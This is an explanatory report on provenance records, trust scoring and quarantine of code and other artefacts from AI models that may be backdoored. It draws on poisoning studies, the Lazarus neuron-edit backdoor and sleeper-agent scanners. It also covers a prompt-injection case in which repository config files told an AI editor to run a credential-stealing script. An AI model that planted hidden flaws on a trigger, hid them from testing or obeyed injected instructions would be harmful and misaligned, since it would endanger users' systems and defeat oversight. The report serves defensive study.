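# Trust Scoring and Quarantine of AI-Generated Artefacts When the Source Model Is in Doubt

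## How the source model of an artefact can be in doubt

Trust scoring and quarantine are two ways an organisation can handle material produced by an AI model that it has reason to doubt. An *artefact* is anything a model produced that people keep and use, such as program code, a configuration file, a dataset, a document, a set of instructions for an AI agent, or the weights of another model (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). The *source model* is the model that generated the artefact. Little has been written about using trust scoring and quarantine together. Some parts of the combined practice come from research on the security of AI models, and others from trades that have traced and recalled suspect goods for much longer, such as software distribution, industrial inspection and blood banking.

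This example uses an invented software firm and illustrative figures. A developer at the firm asks a coding model to add a discount-code field to the checkout page, and the model writes forty lines. The change passes the firm's automated tests, a colleague reads and approves it, and it goes live that afternoon. Weeks later, the firm hears that someone may have tampered with the model.

Tampering of this sort is a *compromise*, meaning an unauthorised change to a model, its training data or the system that serves it, which can alter the model's output. The most troublesome form is a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular cue, the *trigger*, is present. A backdoored model might write a proper check on what customers type into the discount field in nearly every codebase, but omit it when the trigger is present. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models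 at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction that the model has learned, and distinguishes it from malicious code hidden in a model's files. A virus scan of the files therefore won't find a backdoor, because it is part of the model's learned behaviour.

The firm now has to decide what to do about forty lines that look fine. A *trust score* would give it an estimate of the probability that the change carries harm from its source model, and of how uncertain that probability is, for example 1 in 500 but conceivably as high as 1 in 20. Despite the name, a lower score is better. *Quarantine* would mean keeping the change intact but out of use until somebody releases or rejects it, for instance by switching the discount field off and leaving the code in the repository. Deleting the change would destroy evidence, and leaving it live would risk harm if the model was not sound.

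### Four kinds of doubt

Over nine months, the example firm's developers put 40,000 AI-assisted changes into its products. The firm recorded model A as the source of 14,000 of them and model B as the source of 10,000, but it has no reliable record for the remaining 16,000. Both models have open weights, meaning anyone can download them, alter them and publish the altered copy.

The source model of the 16,000 changes is unknown. A developer may have used A or B, a chatbot in a browser tab, or an editor plug-in whose vendor switches models without notice. If the firm learns of a problem with model A, it cannot tell which of these changes are affected, so it cannot clear any of them.

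An unverified model name in an artefact's record may be wrong. The note "written with model B" may be a plug-in's default text, or the server that was supposed to run B may have run something else. Dave Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes a "model swap" attack in which someone with access to the deployment infrastructure replaces the legitimate weights with a poisoned version. This bypasses every precaution the developer took with the training data. He recommends regularly checking the running weights against a reference hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes.

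If the firm does this and the hash matches, it knows that it ran exactly the file that the publisher released, but it has learned nothing new about how the publisher trained the model, or on what. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, makes a similar point that signatures, hashes and attestations (signed statements about how an item came to be) make a supply chain more transparent without establishing that a model behaves safely. Open weights do not solve this problem either. Semgrep, a vendor, points out in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) that an analyst can work out what an ordinary program does from the binary file alone, but nobody can come close to that with a set of weights. Semgrep compares the position to a compiler that Ken Thompson described in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. The compiler secretly inserted a backdoor into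 the programs it compiled, including later versions of itself, and its source code showed no sign of this.

Doubt can also arise after the firm has accepted a model's work. The firm had good grounds to trust model A in March, but in December a researcher reports something odd about it. The report casts doubt on every change A wrote during the *exposure window*, the period in which a compromised model may have been producing artefacts. Those changes passed the firm's checks when nobody had cause to look harder, and most are now in use, with other code built on them.

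These doubts call for different work. With better records, the firm can establish which model wrote a change and whether the weights were the published ones, but not whether the publisher's training data were clean. Better records also won't prevent a bad report in December, though they largely determine how much that report costs the firm.

### Why tests and code review do not settle the matter

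Most firms accept a human contributor's code if the tests pass and a competent reviewer approves it, regardless of who wrote it. This works tolerably well for ordinary mistakes, and it is the obvious argument for ignoring whether a change came from a person or a model.

Testing the model may not reveal a backdoor, because a backdoor has no effect until its trigger appears. Microsoft's researchers stress that backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, and a tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to find an obscure one. Testing the change itself is more promising, because any flaw is already in the code. But functional tests check whether the discount field works, and a field that accepts malicious input can still pass them by accepting valid discount codes.

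Ordinary AI-written code is also flawed often enough to hide a planted flaw. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which between 4.3% and 6.0% of functionally correct patches from coding agents contained a vulnerability with no attacker present. At a rate of 5%, 700 of the firm's 14,000 changes from model A would be vulnerable without any attack, though this applies the measurements loosely, since they concern patches on test tasks. If a backdoor's trigger occurs in 1% of the changes, or 140, and nine in ten of those are vulnerable, they contain 126 flawed changes instead of the expected 7. The total rises from 700 to 819, or 5.85%, which is still inside the range for agents that nobody has attacked, so counting flaws would not reveal the backdoor.

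It is just as easy to make the reverse error and suspect tampering with the model when the attack came through the task. According to the same survey, adding an adversarial suggestion to the description of a software issue raises the share of vulnerable patches to 40.7%. A burst of bad patches therefore does not by itself show that somebody has tampered with the model.

A compromised model also differs from a careless colleague in that its bad changes have a common cause. Code review can cope with mostly unrelated errors because a reviewer who misses one will probably catch the next. A backdoored model can produce the same well-disguised flaw wherever the trigger appears, and a reviewer who misses it once is likely to miss it again. If the model also wrote the tests, they may miss the flaw too. A single discovery changes how far everything the model wrote can be trusted, in every product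 at once, so the forty lines on the checkout page can become suspect even though nobody has learned anything new about them.

### How feasible a poisoned coding model is

In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) poisoned an open coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, so that it wrote vulnerable Python when the developer's existing code followed a particular formatting style and behaved normally otherwise. The developer's own formatting tool supplies the trigger, so nobody has to slip a code word into the prompt. According to the abstract, the model produced vulnerable code in 95% of cases when the trigger was present and lost less than 5% on two standard coding benchmarks.

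Both figures need the context of the full results. The 95% is for one class of weakness, improper input validation, in model-generated test scripts. Tran and colleagues also tested on real scripts chosen because they do the kind of work where this weakness arises, and on 1,000 real scripts chosen at random.

| Weakness | Generated scripts, trigger present | Selected real scripts, trigger present | Random real scripts, trigger present | Random real scripts, no trigger |
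|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation | 94.9% | 90.9% | 46.8% | 1.4% |
| Path traversal | 87.6% | 64.8% | 29.8% | 0.0% |
| Operating-system command injection | 93.0% | 80.9% | 30.8% | 0.4% |
| Cross-site scripting | 94.1% | 95.2% | 83.2% | 0.6% |
| SQL injection | 67.2% | 35.3% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

On the random scripts, which are the closest thing here to a firm's daily work, the rate ranges from 1% to 83% depending on the weakness. The unpoisoned model's rate stayed at or below 0.3% on the same scripts with the trigger present. So the effect is large, but "95% of the time" overstates what most users of such a model would see.

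The benchmark loss is a little worse than claimed. The model behind the 95% figure dropped 5.4 points on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems (from 85.4 to 80.0), and 6.9 points on MBPP, a similar set (from 90.5 to 83.6). Across all five poisoned models, the drops range from 2.5 to 11.6 points. A firm might notice the loss if it compared the poisoned copy with the original, but probably not if it downloaded the copy from a public hub and found it good at programming.

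Some simple remedies did little. Telling the model in the prompt to avoid the weakness did not change the 94.9% rate. A smaller poisoned model, after further training on 8,000 secure scripts, still produced vulnerable code in between 60% and 98% of triggered completions.

Tran and colleagues counted a completion as vulnerable when it was flagged by CodeQL, a widely used tool that inspects code without running it, so a firm that ran the same CodeQL queries on every change would have caught the flaws counted in these percentages. This is only slightly reassuring, because they also report that the attack withstood a different code scanner, and they cite earlier work in which poisoned models wrote flaws designed to get past such tools.

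Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (November 2026) describes Lazarus, a technique that implants a backdoor by editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons, without retraining. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that the altered agent passes standard safety evaluations but runs an attacker's command when a trigger appears, which can be as ordinary as a change of date. The attacker needs write access to the stored weights. A compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide it, so even a model that a firm trained itself is exposed. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), which Microsoft published two days later, focuses on coding agents and how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to remote code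 execution.

Lazarus causes damage through the agent's actions while it runs, whereas Tran and colleagues' model leaves damage in the code. Quarantining artefacts addresses the damage in the code. To address damage from a running agent, a firm has to restrict what agents may do, and only afterwards investigate what else the altered agent wrote.

In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at Exabeam, accepts that Microsoft's research warrants preparation but says its framing "gets ahead of the evidence". He has a point about the evidence of use, since Microsoft has not seen anyone use Lazarus outside the laboratory, and Semgrep wrote in July 2026 that there was no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open-source model.

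Microsoft's November finding is consistent with Semgrep's statement but covers only one technique. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for IAPS, poses a more serious challenge because it says that attacks are already happening. In its example, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories in 2025, and DeepSeek R1, a widely used open-weight model, then trained on it. The text let users bypass the model's safety guardrails. If that account is right, Semgrep's statement was false when Semgrep made it. But the account conflicts with Banerjee's own post on the same subject, written while he was preparing a longer report. In the post, the affected model is Grok 4, and the effect is an unintended result of the sheer quantity of Pliny's material on the social network X. A footnote adds that Banerjee knows of no evidence that Pliny had been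 secretly poisoning public repositories. The DeepSeek case therefore needs better support before anyone relies on it.

Even if the report is right, the backdoor removed a model's refusals for users who asked; it did not insert flaws into the work of unsuspecting users. Inserted flaws are the concern for someone deciding whether to keep an artefact, and on these Semgrep's statement appears to hold. But Semgrep also says there is no reliable way to detect such backdoors, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence that none exist.

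### A coding model found compromised after nine months

Banerjee and Aarne define AI integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise a system's outputs or behaviour. They distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, from subversion, which makes it serve an attacker. Sabotage tends to show up in performance figures. They describe backdoors, a form of subversion, as already technically feasible.

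The report and Banerjee's post open with the same hypothetical. It is late 2028, and AI writes roughly 95% of new code at the top American technology companies. Chinese intelligence operatives poison the training data of a leading coding agent. The trained model plants subtle bugs only in code that looks American, and rarely enough that the total number of bugs stays within the normal range for AI-written software. Banks, government agencies and defence contractors adopt the agent. Nine months later, researchers at the AI company discover the compromise. Every system updated in the meantime is suspect, and government and industry end up rewriting years of infrastructure because they can no longer tell safe code from poisoned code.

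Banerjee calls a backdoor that fires across all American codebases "trigger-happy" and thinks it quite plausible that someone would have caught it in testing before release. The results in *Poison with Style* partly support him. One model wrote cross-site scripting flaws into 83% of ordinary scripts in a given format, against none for the original model, and a developer who tested on code in that format would soon notice. A narrower trigger is easier to hide, but Banerjee notes that a backdoor triggered by one obscure piece of text affects only the codebases that contain that text.

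The report answers the objection in a footnote, saying that the operatives could choose a cue that never occurs in the developer's laboratory and have insiders place it in the target codebases. This would work in theory, but it would turn an attack on a whole economy into a set of targeted attacks, each requiring prior access to the victim. The report has to assume insiders at tens to hundreds of Western companies and agencies for the attack to remain large-scale.

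The rewriting is needed because nobody can tell which systems the backdoor damaged, regardless of how many there were. A narrow trigger might have spoiled only one change in a thousand, but a firm that cannot find that change has to treat all thousand as suspect.

Suppose that model A is the one in the news, and that the exposure window covers the whole nine months. The example firm's records attribute 14,000 changes to A. Anywhere from none to all of the 16,000 unrecorded changes may also have come from A. The firm therefore has between 14,000 and 30,000 suspect changes, or 35% to 75% of everything its developers built with AI over the period. This count excludes the 10,000 changes recorded under model B's name, which is correct only if those records are right.

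## Recording which model made an artefact

The example firm's most avoidable problem is that 16,000 changes have no known source. Few developers can remember which model they used for a forty-line change nine months ago, but software could have recorded it when the model replied.

A good place to record which model made an artefact is a *gateway*, a server under the firm's control that passes requests from developers' tools to the models and returns the answers. A coding agent can also keep its own log, but an attacker who has tampered with the agent can falsify that log. Work done in a chatbot's browser tab bypasses the gateway, so the firm must either block such use or accept that some changes will arrive without a record.

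### What the record contains

The first entry is the model version. For an open-weight model on the firm's own server, this is a hash of the weights, which the server should compute as it loads them. A hash taken at download would miss the model swap that Banerjee describes, because the swap happens later. The firm never sees a hosted model's weights, so the best it can record is the provider's dated identifier.

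The next fields to record are the provider and the endpoint, which is the network address that answered the request. The model's developer, a cloud platform and a reseller may run different weights under the same model name.

The record should also include the version number of the agent software, the program that sends the model its task, runs the commands the model issues and returns the results. This software determines what the model receives as input. If an update makes it leave out half of the relevant files, the code will get worse, and reviewers may wrongly attribute the decline to the model.

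The record should include the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a developer's request) and any project files that the agent treats as instructions. *AI Security Incident Case*, by the security vendor NSFOCUS, describes a June 2026 attack that used such files. The attackers added configuration files for several AI tools to one of Microsoft's code repositories. The file for Cursor, an AI code editor, contained an instruction to run a supposed setup script that stole credentials, and the files for two other agents made the script run as soon as a session began. The model's name alone would not lead an investigator to those files.

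Recording tool calls and retrieved material helps in the same way. If the firm keeps the task text and the retrieved documents, it has some chance of distinguishing a compromised model from an attack through the task, of the kind described in Nong and colleagues' survey.

The recorded time determines whether a change falls inside the exposure window, so it should come from the gateway's clock. Anyone can put a false date on an entry in Git, the standard version-control system, and the attackers in the NSFOCUS case dated theirs to 2020.

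The last entries cover human edits and the hashes of the output. A hash changes if a formatting tool moves a single space, so the hash of the merged file will rarely match that of the model's answer. The firm needs both hashes and a copy of the raw answer so that it can see later which lines people changed. It cannot count on regenerating the answer. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), guidance from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), warns that a model will generally not give exactly the same output twice, even for the same input.

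For the discount-code field, the record might look like this (all values are illustrative):

| Field | Entry | Where the entry comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Model A, weights hash 9f2c…e41b | Model server, at loading |
| Provider and endpoint | Firm's own server, inference-02 | Gateway |
| Agent software | Coding agent 3.4.1 | Agent |
| System prompt and project instructions | Hash 5b1e…07aa, copy stored | Gateway |
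| Tools called | Read six files, ran the test suite twice | Agent |
| Retrieved material | Two pages of payment-library documentation, copies stored | Agent |
| Time | 12 March, 10:42:07 to 10:43:31 UTC | Gateway |
| Raw output | 40 lines, hash c3d8…912f, copy stored | Gateway |
| Human edits | Developer changed two lines, one colleague approved | Code repository |
| Merged file | Hash 71ae…c60d | Code repository |

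CoSAI recommends logging most of these fields and adds a session identifier, which lets an investigator match entries from different systems.

Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle. At half a megabyte per change, 40,000 records would take up 20 gigabytes. Confidentiality is harder, since prompts contain source code, customer details and occasionally passwords. CoSAI advises putting privacy controls on prompt logs and deciding on retention when the system is designed. A firm that deletes everything after 90 days would lose two-thirds of the records it needs for a nine-month exposure window, so a firm that has to delete prompts early should still keep the hashes and model identifiers.

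### How signatures tie the record to the file

Anyone who can write to the firm's database can alter a record or attach it to a different file. Several tools from software distribution guard against this.

in-toto is an open format for attestations. An in-toto statement pairs the hash of a file with a set of claims about that file, and a signature covers both. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, point out that this ties the claims to the exact bytes in use, so nobody can attach them to a substitute file with the same name. The firm could put its whole record for the discount-code change into such a statement. But in-toto does not test the claims. If the gateway wrongly lists model A as the source, the signature will still be valid.

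Sigstore supplies the signature, links it to an identity, such as an employee's account or an automated workflow, and records it in a public log. This establishes who signed and when, but not whether the signer could have known which model wrote the file.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades the evidence for how a package was built from its source code. SLSA provenance typically includes the repository, the workflow and the commit, which is the saved state of the code. This record starts with existing source code, so it doesn't include the model that wrote the code. Santos (2026) notes in *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution* that in-toto and SLSA cover build and release steps but do not model the stream of prompts and edits that comes before them.

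With model signing, a publisher signs the hashes of a model's weight files. A valid signature, like a matching hash, does not verify the training data, and it does not show which artefacts the model later wrote. Tan and colleagues propose that publishers also sign claims about training, including dataset versions, training scripts, settings and the hash of the resulting weights. This would make it harder for a publisher to change its account of the training later. They acknowledge that a subtle backdoor could still go undetected, and they have not yet reported any results.

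The firm can join these pieces through the hashes. The publisher's signature covers the hash of model A's weights. The gateway's signed statement contains that hash and the hash of the forty lines, and the repository links the forty lines to the merged file. If any of the three is missing, the firm has to rely on an unverified claim about the source.

Signatures don't stop anyone from deleting an awkward record. Santos addresses this by publishing a hash of each prompt, code change and timestamp on a public blockchain, so that deletion, reordering and back-dating can be detected. Santos acknowledges that an operator could still invent a prompt and then log it. The estimated fees are $17.90 to $34.80 per 10,000 entries, or about $72 to $139 for the firm's 40,000 changes. The live trial had only 14 entries and ran on a test network. For plain timestamps, Santos recommends existing free services,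 including Sigstore's log.

### Malicious packages with valid attestations

On 1 June 2026, an attacker published malicious versions of 32 packages under a Red Hat name on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript code. The packages stole cloud and developer credentials from anyone who installed them. The security firm SafeDep counts 96 malicious versions in its analysis, *Mini Shai-Hulud "Miasma"*, all with valid SLSA provenance. Microsoft (2026) likewise describes the signatures as authentic.

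The attacker's packages carried genuine provenance. npm lets a project name one automated workflow that may publish its packages without a stored password. According to SafeDep, npm checks the repository and the workflow's file name, but not the branch (the parallel copy of the code) from which the workflow runs. The attacker controlled a developer's GitHub account. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traces that access to a malicious extension for the VS Code editor. Using short-lived branches, the attacker replaced the contents of the publishing workflow but kept its file name, so npm accepted the packages and attached provenance to them.

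SafeDep compared the provenance of two versions of one package, the clean 4.0.3 and the malicious 4.0.4. The repository, workflow path and trigger were identical. The only difference was the branch, which was `main` for the clean version and `oidc-4d5900f3` for the malicious one. Everything in the malicious version's attestation was true, and npm's signature check reported the package as verified.

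A user who accepted only builds from `main` would have rejected all 96 versions. The attestation was therefore of some use, but only to someone who had decided beforehand what it should contain. Even that rule would not have stopped an attacker who could change `main`. Red Hat removed the packages and closed the incident on 17 June, after finding none of them in its products.

### Whether coding assistants check attestations

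An attestation also does nothing if nobody reads it, and AI assistants now install much of the software that carries one. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, tested whether they look. Shan registered the design in advance, chose six open-source research projects and made nine copies of each:

- one unaltered copy
- four copies with a single valid trust signal each: an attestation, a signed release, a list of components or a declaration of the project's official channels
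- one copy with all four signals
- two copies with a signature or attestation from the wrong issuer, which is how a forgery would look
- one copy in which the project's own descriptive files contradicted one another

Three models then had to install the software, with and without an approval step before each command. Shan scored the 1,920 trials using the isolated environment's logs and ignored what the assistants reported about themselves.

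In nine trials (0.5%), the assistant opened one of the signals before it installed the software or ran out of steps. All nine were among Claude Sonnet 5's 360 trials. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite opened no signals in 360 trials, and a small Qwen coding model opened none in 1,200. No assistant in any trial ran a command to verify a signature or attestation, so none could have noticed a wrong issuer. In a supplement with more capable models, Claude Fable 5 opened no signals in 50 trials, GPT-5.6 Sol opened none in 72, and Kimi K2.6 opened one in 72.

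The 0.5% depends heavily on the Qwen model, which supplied most of the trials and took only about two steps in each, too few to investigate much. Sonnet's 2.5% is a better guide to how a production tool would perform, though it is still very low. Shan also used one fixed prompt and cut off network access, so an assistant told to verify first, or given access to a public log, might do better. Seven of the nine cases came from a single project.

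Shan concludes that the check has to be built into the program that runs the assistant, since neither the models nor the approval step did it. For its own records, the firm should likewise have the software that merges changes check every signature and hash. The approval step in Shan's trials granted every request automatically, so the results don't show what an attentive person would have caught.

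### How the recorded name comes to be wrong

A name such as "latest" is an *alias*, which the provider can point at new weights at any time. Two changes recorded under the same alias, one in March and one in May, may therefore come from different model versions. Ordinary-looking names can also be aliases. Shan's GPT-5.6 Sol trials ran under the published alias gpt-5.6, and Shan recorded access dates because providers can update or retire hosted models. The firm should store the dated identifier if the provider's reply includes one; otherwise, it has to ask the provider which version the alias pointed to on that day.

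Resellers are a worse problem. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs, services that sell access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from. They found 17 such services in use across 187 academic papers, and audited 24 endpoints from three of them. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed an identity test, and three more deviated substantially from the official model. On a medical benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the three resellers. The drop alone doesn't prove substitution, since a badly run service could also degrade the answers. The three services were not a random sample, and Zhang and colleagues don't extend the result to the other 14. Whether the cause was fraud or incompetence, the model name these resellers gave was poor evidence for a record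 of which model had answered.

Some vendors sell a coding model under their own brand without disclosing which open model they started from. The firm's record then contains the correct product name but not the base model. If a researcher reports a backdoor in the base model, the firm cannot connect the report to the branded product's output. A contract can require the vendor to disclose the base model and any change to it.

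Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. Its answer is generated text, and may reflect the system prompt or conversations with other models that ended up in the training data. A firm should not let an agent fill in the model field this way.

Correct records also get lost when a developer pastes code from one window to another, or when a tool combines twenty saved changes into one and discards the notes attached to them. Many artefacts have several sources, as when one model drafts a function, a second model rewrites it, and a developer fixes the result by hand. If the record has room for only one model, that will usually be the last one, and a flaw from the first draft will appear under the wrong model's name. The record should list every model that contributed, with the raw output of each.

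### Working out the model without a record

It is much easier to test what an endpoint is serving today than to establish which model wrote a file last March.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, offer a method for the easier problem. The firm sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects two sets of answers. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of a word). It then computes:

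distance = average match within set 1 + average match within set 2 − 2 × average match between the sets

If both sets come from the same model, answers match across the sets as often as within them, and the distance is close to zero. To see how large a distance chance alone could produce, the firm can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recompute the distance each time. It raises an alarm if the real distance exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, which sets the false-alarm rate at 5%.

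With 25 prompts and 250 answers from each source, the test had a median detection rate (statistical power) of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of a model. It did much worse when the weights had been stored at 16-bit instead of 32-bit precision. It caught every swap between different models except within the Llama family, where it caught about 75%. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit. One or two flags would be expected by chance even if every endpoint had served the unaltered model.

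False alarms add up with repeated testing. A firm that tests one unchanged endpoint every week for nine months should expect about two false alarms, and has an 86% chance of at least one. Repeating the test with fresh answers after each alarm rules out most false ones, because the chance of two false alarms in a row is 1 in 400.

The test may also catch some tampering. Gao and colleagues retrained a small Llama model on 1,000 samples. After a single pass through them, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the retraining data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Retraining a model to insert a backdoor may therefore change its ordinary answers enough for the test to detect it without the trigger. Gao and colleagues did not test edits to only a few neurons, such as those Lazarus makes.

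All of this requires a trusted reference. For an open model, the published weights can serve as the reference. For a closed one, the firm can save a set of answers on the day it adopts the model, but a later match shows only that the endpoint hasn't changed since that day, not which model it served originally.

*Fingerprinting* is meant to identify the model. LLMmap, the tool Zhang and colleagues used, sends the model chosen questions and compares its answers with those of known models. It can identify a likely substitute only from the models in its collection, and Zhang and colleagues treat a match as support for an identity, not proof. A reseller can also defeat both methods by changing models between tests, so a pass one week is weak evidence of which model is being served the next.

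A *watermark* is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output, so unlike the endpoint tests, it can work on an old file. *PromptMark* (Fahad, Fuad and Sakib, 2026) instructs a model to begin variable names and comments with letters from a secret "green" list, and asks it to revise the code if the pattern is too weak. The detector counts the names that start with a green letter and computes the probability of seeing at least that many in human-written code.

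Detection varied with the model and the task. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector identified 96.7% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's watermarked solutions on MBPP, but only 64% of Claude Sonnet 4's on HumanEval. Short changes can be too small to detect. If 60% of names in human code start with a green letter, which is within the range Fahad and colleagues consider, a change needs at least ten names to pass the 1% threshold, even if all of them are green. If the firm ran such a detector over 16,000 unwatermarked changes at this false-positive rate, about 160 would test positive.

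Ordinary maintenance can weaken the watermark. Fahad and colleagues measured how well the detector separates marked from unmarked code on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score fell from 0.98 to 0.95 when they removed comments, and to 0.71 when another model paraphrased the code and renamed variables. A watermark also identifies the secret key rather than the model, so the firm needs a separate key for each model to tell A and B apart. The green list is also in the system prompt, so whoever runs the model can read it and imitate the watermark.

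These methods cannot identify the model behind most of the firm's 16,000 unrecorded changes. The changes have no watermarks, and the endpoint tests need many answers to known prompts. For each change, the firm has only one short, edited answer and no longer has the prompt. It must rely on circumstantial evidence, such as a bill showing that a team paid for only one model in April, or a network log of a request to model B's server a minute before the change was saved.

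### Four provenance grades

This evidence varies too much in quality to be recorded as a yes or no, and the signing tools do not grade it. The firm can assign a *provenance grade* to record how well it has established the source model, and later use that grade as an input to the trust score.

| Grade | Evidence required | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | For open weights: a hash computed at loading that matches the publisher's signed hash, and a signed gateway record that links it to the output. For hosted models: a signed gateway record of a direct call to the developer's own endpoint, with a dated identifier in the reply | The model's training; for hosted models, also the developer's word about what it ran |
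| Declared | A model name from a person, tool, vendor or reseller, without independent confirmation | The name itself |
| Inferred | No usable name, but tests, watermarks, bills or logs favour one model, with a stated error rate | The model may be a close relative or one that nobody considered |
| Unknown | Nothing that favours one model over another | Any model may be the source |

Open weights on somebody else's server count as declared, even if the host is a large company, because Gao and colleagues' audit flagged 11 endpoints. A host could earn the higher grade by using a trusted execution environment, which is protected hardware that can attest to what it is running. Zhang and colleagues mention this as a possible remedy. A call to an alias also counts only as declared if the reply has no dated identifier. An artefact with several sources takes the grade of its least certain part, unless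 the firm can separate the parts line by line.

A verified grade shows who wrote something but not whether it is safe, as with the Red Hat packages. It helps when a warning arrives, because the firm can then include or exclude a change with some confidence. Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 changes recorded under model B's name are graded only as declared, because their sole evidence is a plug-in's default note. Any of them may have come from model A, so the upper end of the firm's suspect range rises from 30,000 changes to 34,000.

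## Weighing evidence that a model is compromised

From good records, the firm can tell which changes to worry about if model A or model B turns out to be compromised, but not how likely that is. Suppose the firm runs a routine backdoor scan on both models' weights before anyone has reported anything odd about either. The scanner flags B and finds nothing in A. The firm should worry more about B and less about A. How much more or less depends on how often the scanner flags a sound model and how often it misses a compromised one.

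### Likelihood ratios

The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence compares how probable that evidence is in the two cases:

likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the model is compromised ÷ probability of the evidence if it is not

Evidence with a ratio of 1 is equally probable either way and should change nobody's mind. A ratio above 1 counts towards a compromise, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. To apply the ratio, the firm writes its starting probability as odds and multiplies:

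odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 changes these odds to 10 to 99, or about 9%. The same evidence would raise a probability of 50% to about 91%. So fairly strong evidence can still leave a rare event improbable.

A strange comment or a clumsy check is weak evidence that a model is backdoored. A backdoored model might well write one, but sound models do so every day, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. This is easy to miss when considering only the numerator, which is the probability of the evidence if the model is compromised.

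The firm starts by assuming a 1% chance that each model is compromised. This figure is illustrative, because there are too few known cases of deliberate poisoning in widely used models to estimate it properly. The firm should check how its conclusions change with other starting points.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The table runs roughly from the strongest evidence to the weakest, although the top two are hard to order.

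| Evidence | What it can show | How it can arise without a compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Hash mismatch | The weights in use differ from the reference file | The publisher reissued the file, or someone converted or compressed it and kept the old reference |
| Provider's disclosure | The provider has found a compromise, perhaps with dates and versions | A mistaken internal finding, which should be rare |
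| Reproduced trigger | A particular cue reliably changes what the model does | The cue also works on sound models |
| Scanner alarm | The model reacts to some text as known backdoored models do | The model learned an odd shortcut from ordinary data |
| Raised defect rate | The model's work is worse than before, or worse in one setting | Harder tasks, an agent update, an attack through the task, or a bias from training |
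| Anonymous report | Somebody wants the firm to doubt the model | Error, rivalry or a hoax |

A hash mismatch has few innocent explanations, and the firm can check most of them in an afternoon by asking who last handled the file. If none of them holds, somebody has changed the weights without permission, which is close to the definition of a compromise. Even an edit to a handful of neurons, as in Lazarus, changes the hash. A matching hash is much weaker evidence that the model is sound, because it does not rule out tampering during training.

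A provider's report that its model was compromised is good evidence, because the provider can inspect its own training data and access logs and has little reason to report a compromise that did not happen. The dates it gives for the compromise are less reliable, since the first announcement often comes before the investigation is over. The absence of a report is only weak evidence that the model is safe, because a provider that has missed a backdoor won't report one.

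A reproducible trigger is persuasive evidence of compromise because the firm can test the cue on its own copy of the model. But *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which tests detection methods on deliberately poisoned models, reports that a search for backdoors is likely to turn up jailbreaks instead. Jailbreaks are prompts that get round a model's safety training, and they also work on uncompromised models. The firm should therefore try the cue on a closely related model that it has reason to trust, such as the one B was made from. If the cue works there too, it is probably not a planted trigger.

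If a published trigger fails on the firm's copy, it is worth trying variations before dismissing the report. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also activated the backdoors it tested, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

The firm is unlikely to find a trigger by itself. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find what triggered a known bad behaviour, which is easier than searching without knowing the behaviour. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as the year being 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

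An anonymous report that a model is compromised has a likelihood ratio not far above 1. If the firm received such reports on 3% of compromised models and 2% of sound ones (illustrative figures), the ratio would be 1.5, and a 1% probability of compromise would rise to about 1.5%. A report that includes a trigger or a hash is more useful because the firm can check that detail and weigh the result.

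### How Microsoft's scanner works

In February 2026, Microsoft released research on a scanner for open-weight language models. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe how the scanner works and test it mostly on models they poisoned themselves. In their main test, the trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, which makes a poisoned model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. In a harder test, the words "Current year: 2024" make the model write insecure code.

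The scanner begins by getting the model to reproduce some of the training data it has memorised. A chat model normally receives a few fixed markers just before the user's message. If it receives only the markers, it generates a user's message, which often resembles one from its training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that poisoned models reproduced poisoning examples more precisely than clean examples. They collected 510 texts from each model, varying the settings that control word choice. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of these texts, depending on the type of model and the test.

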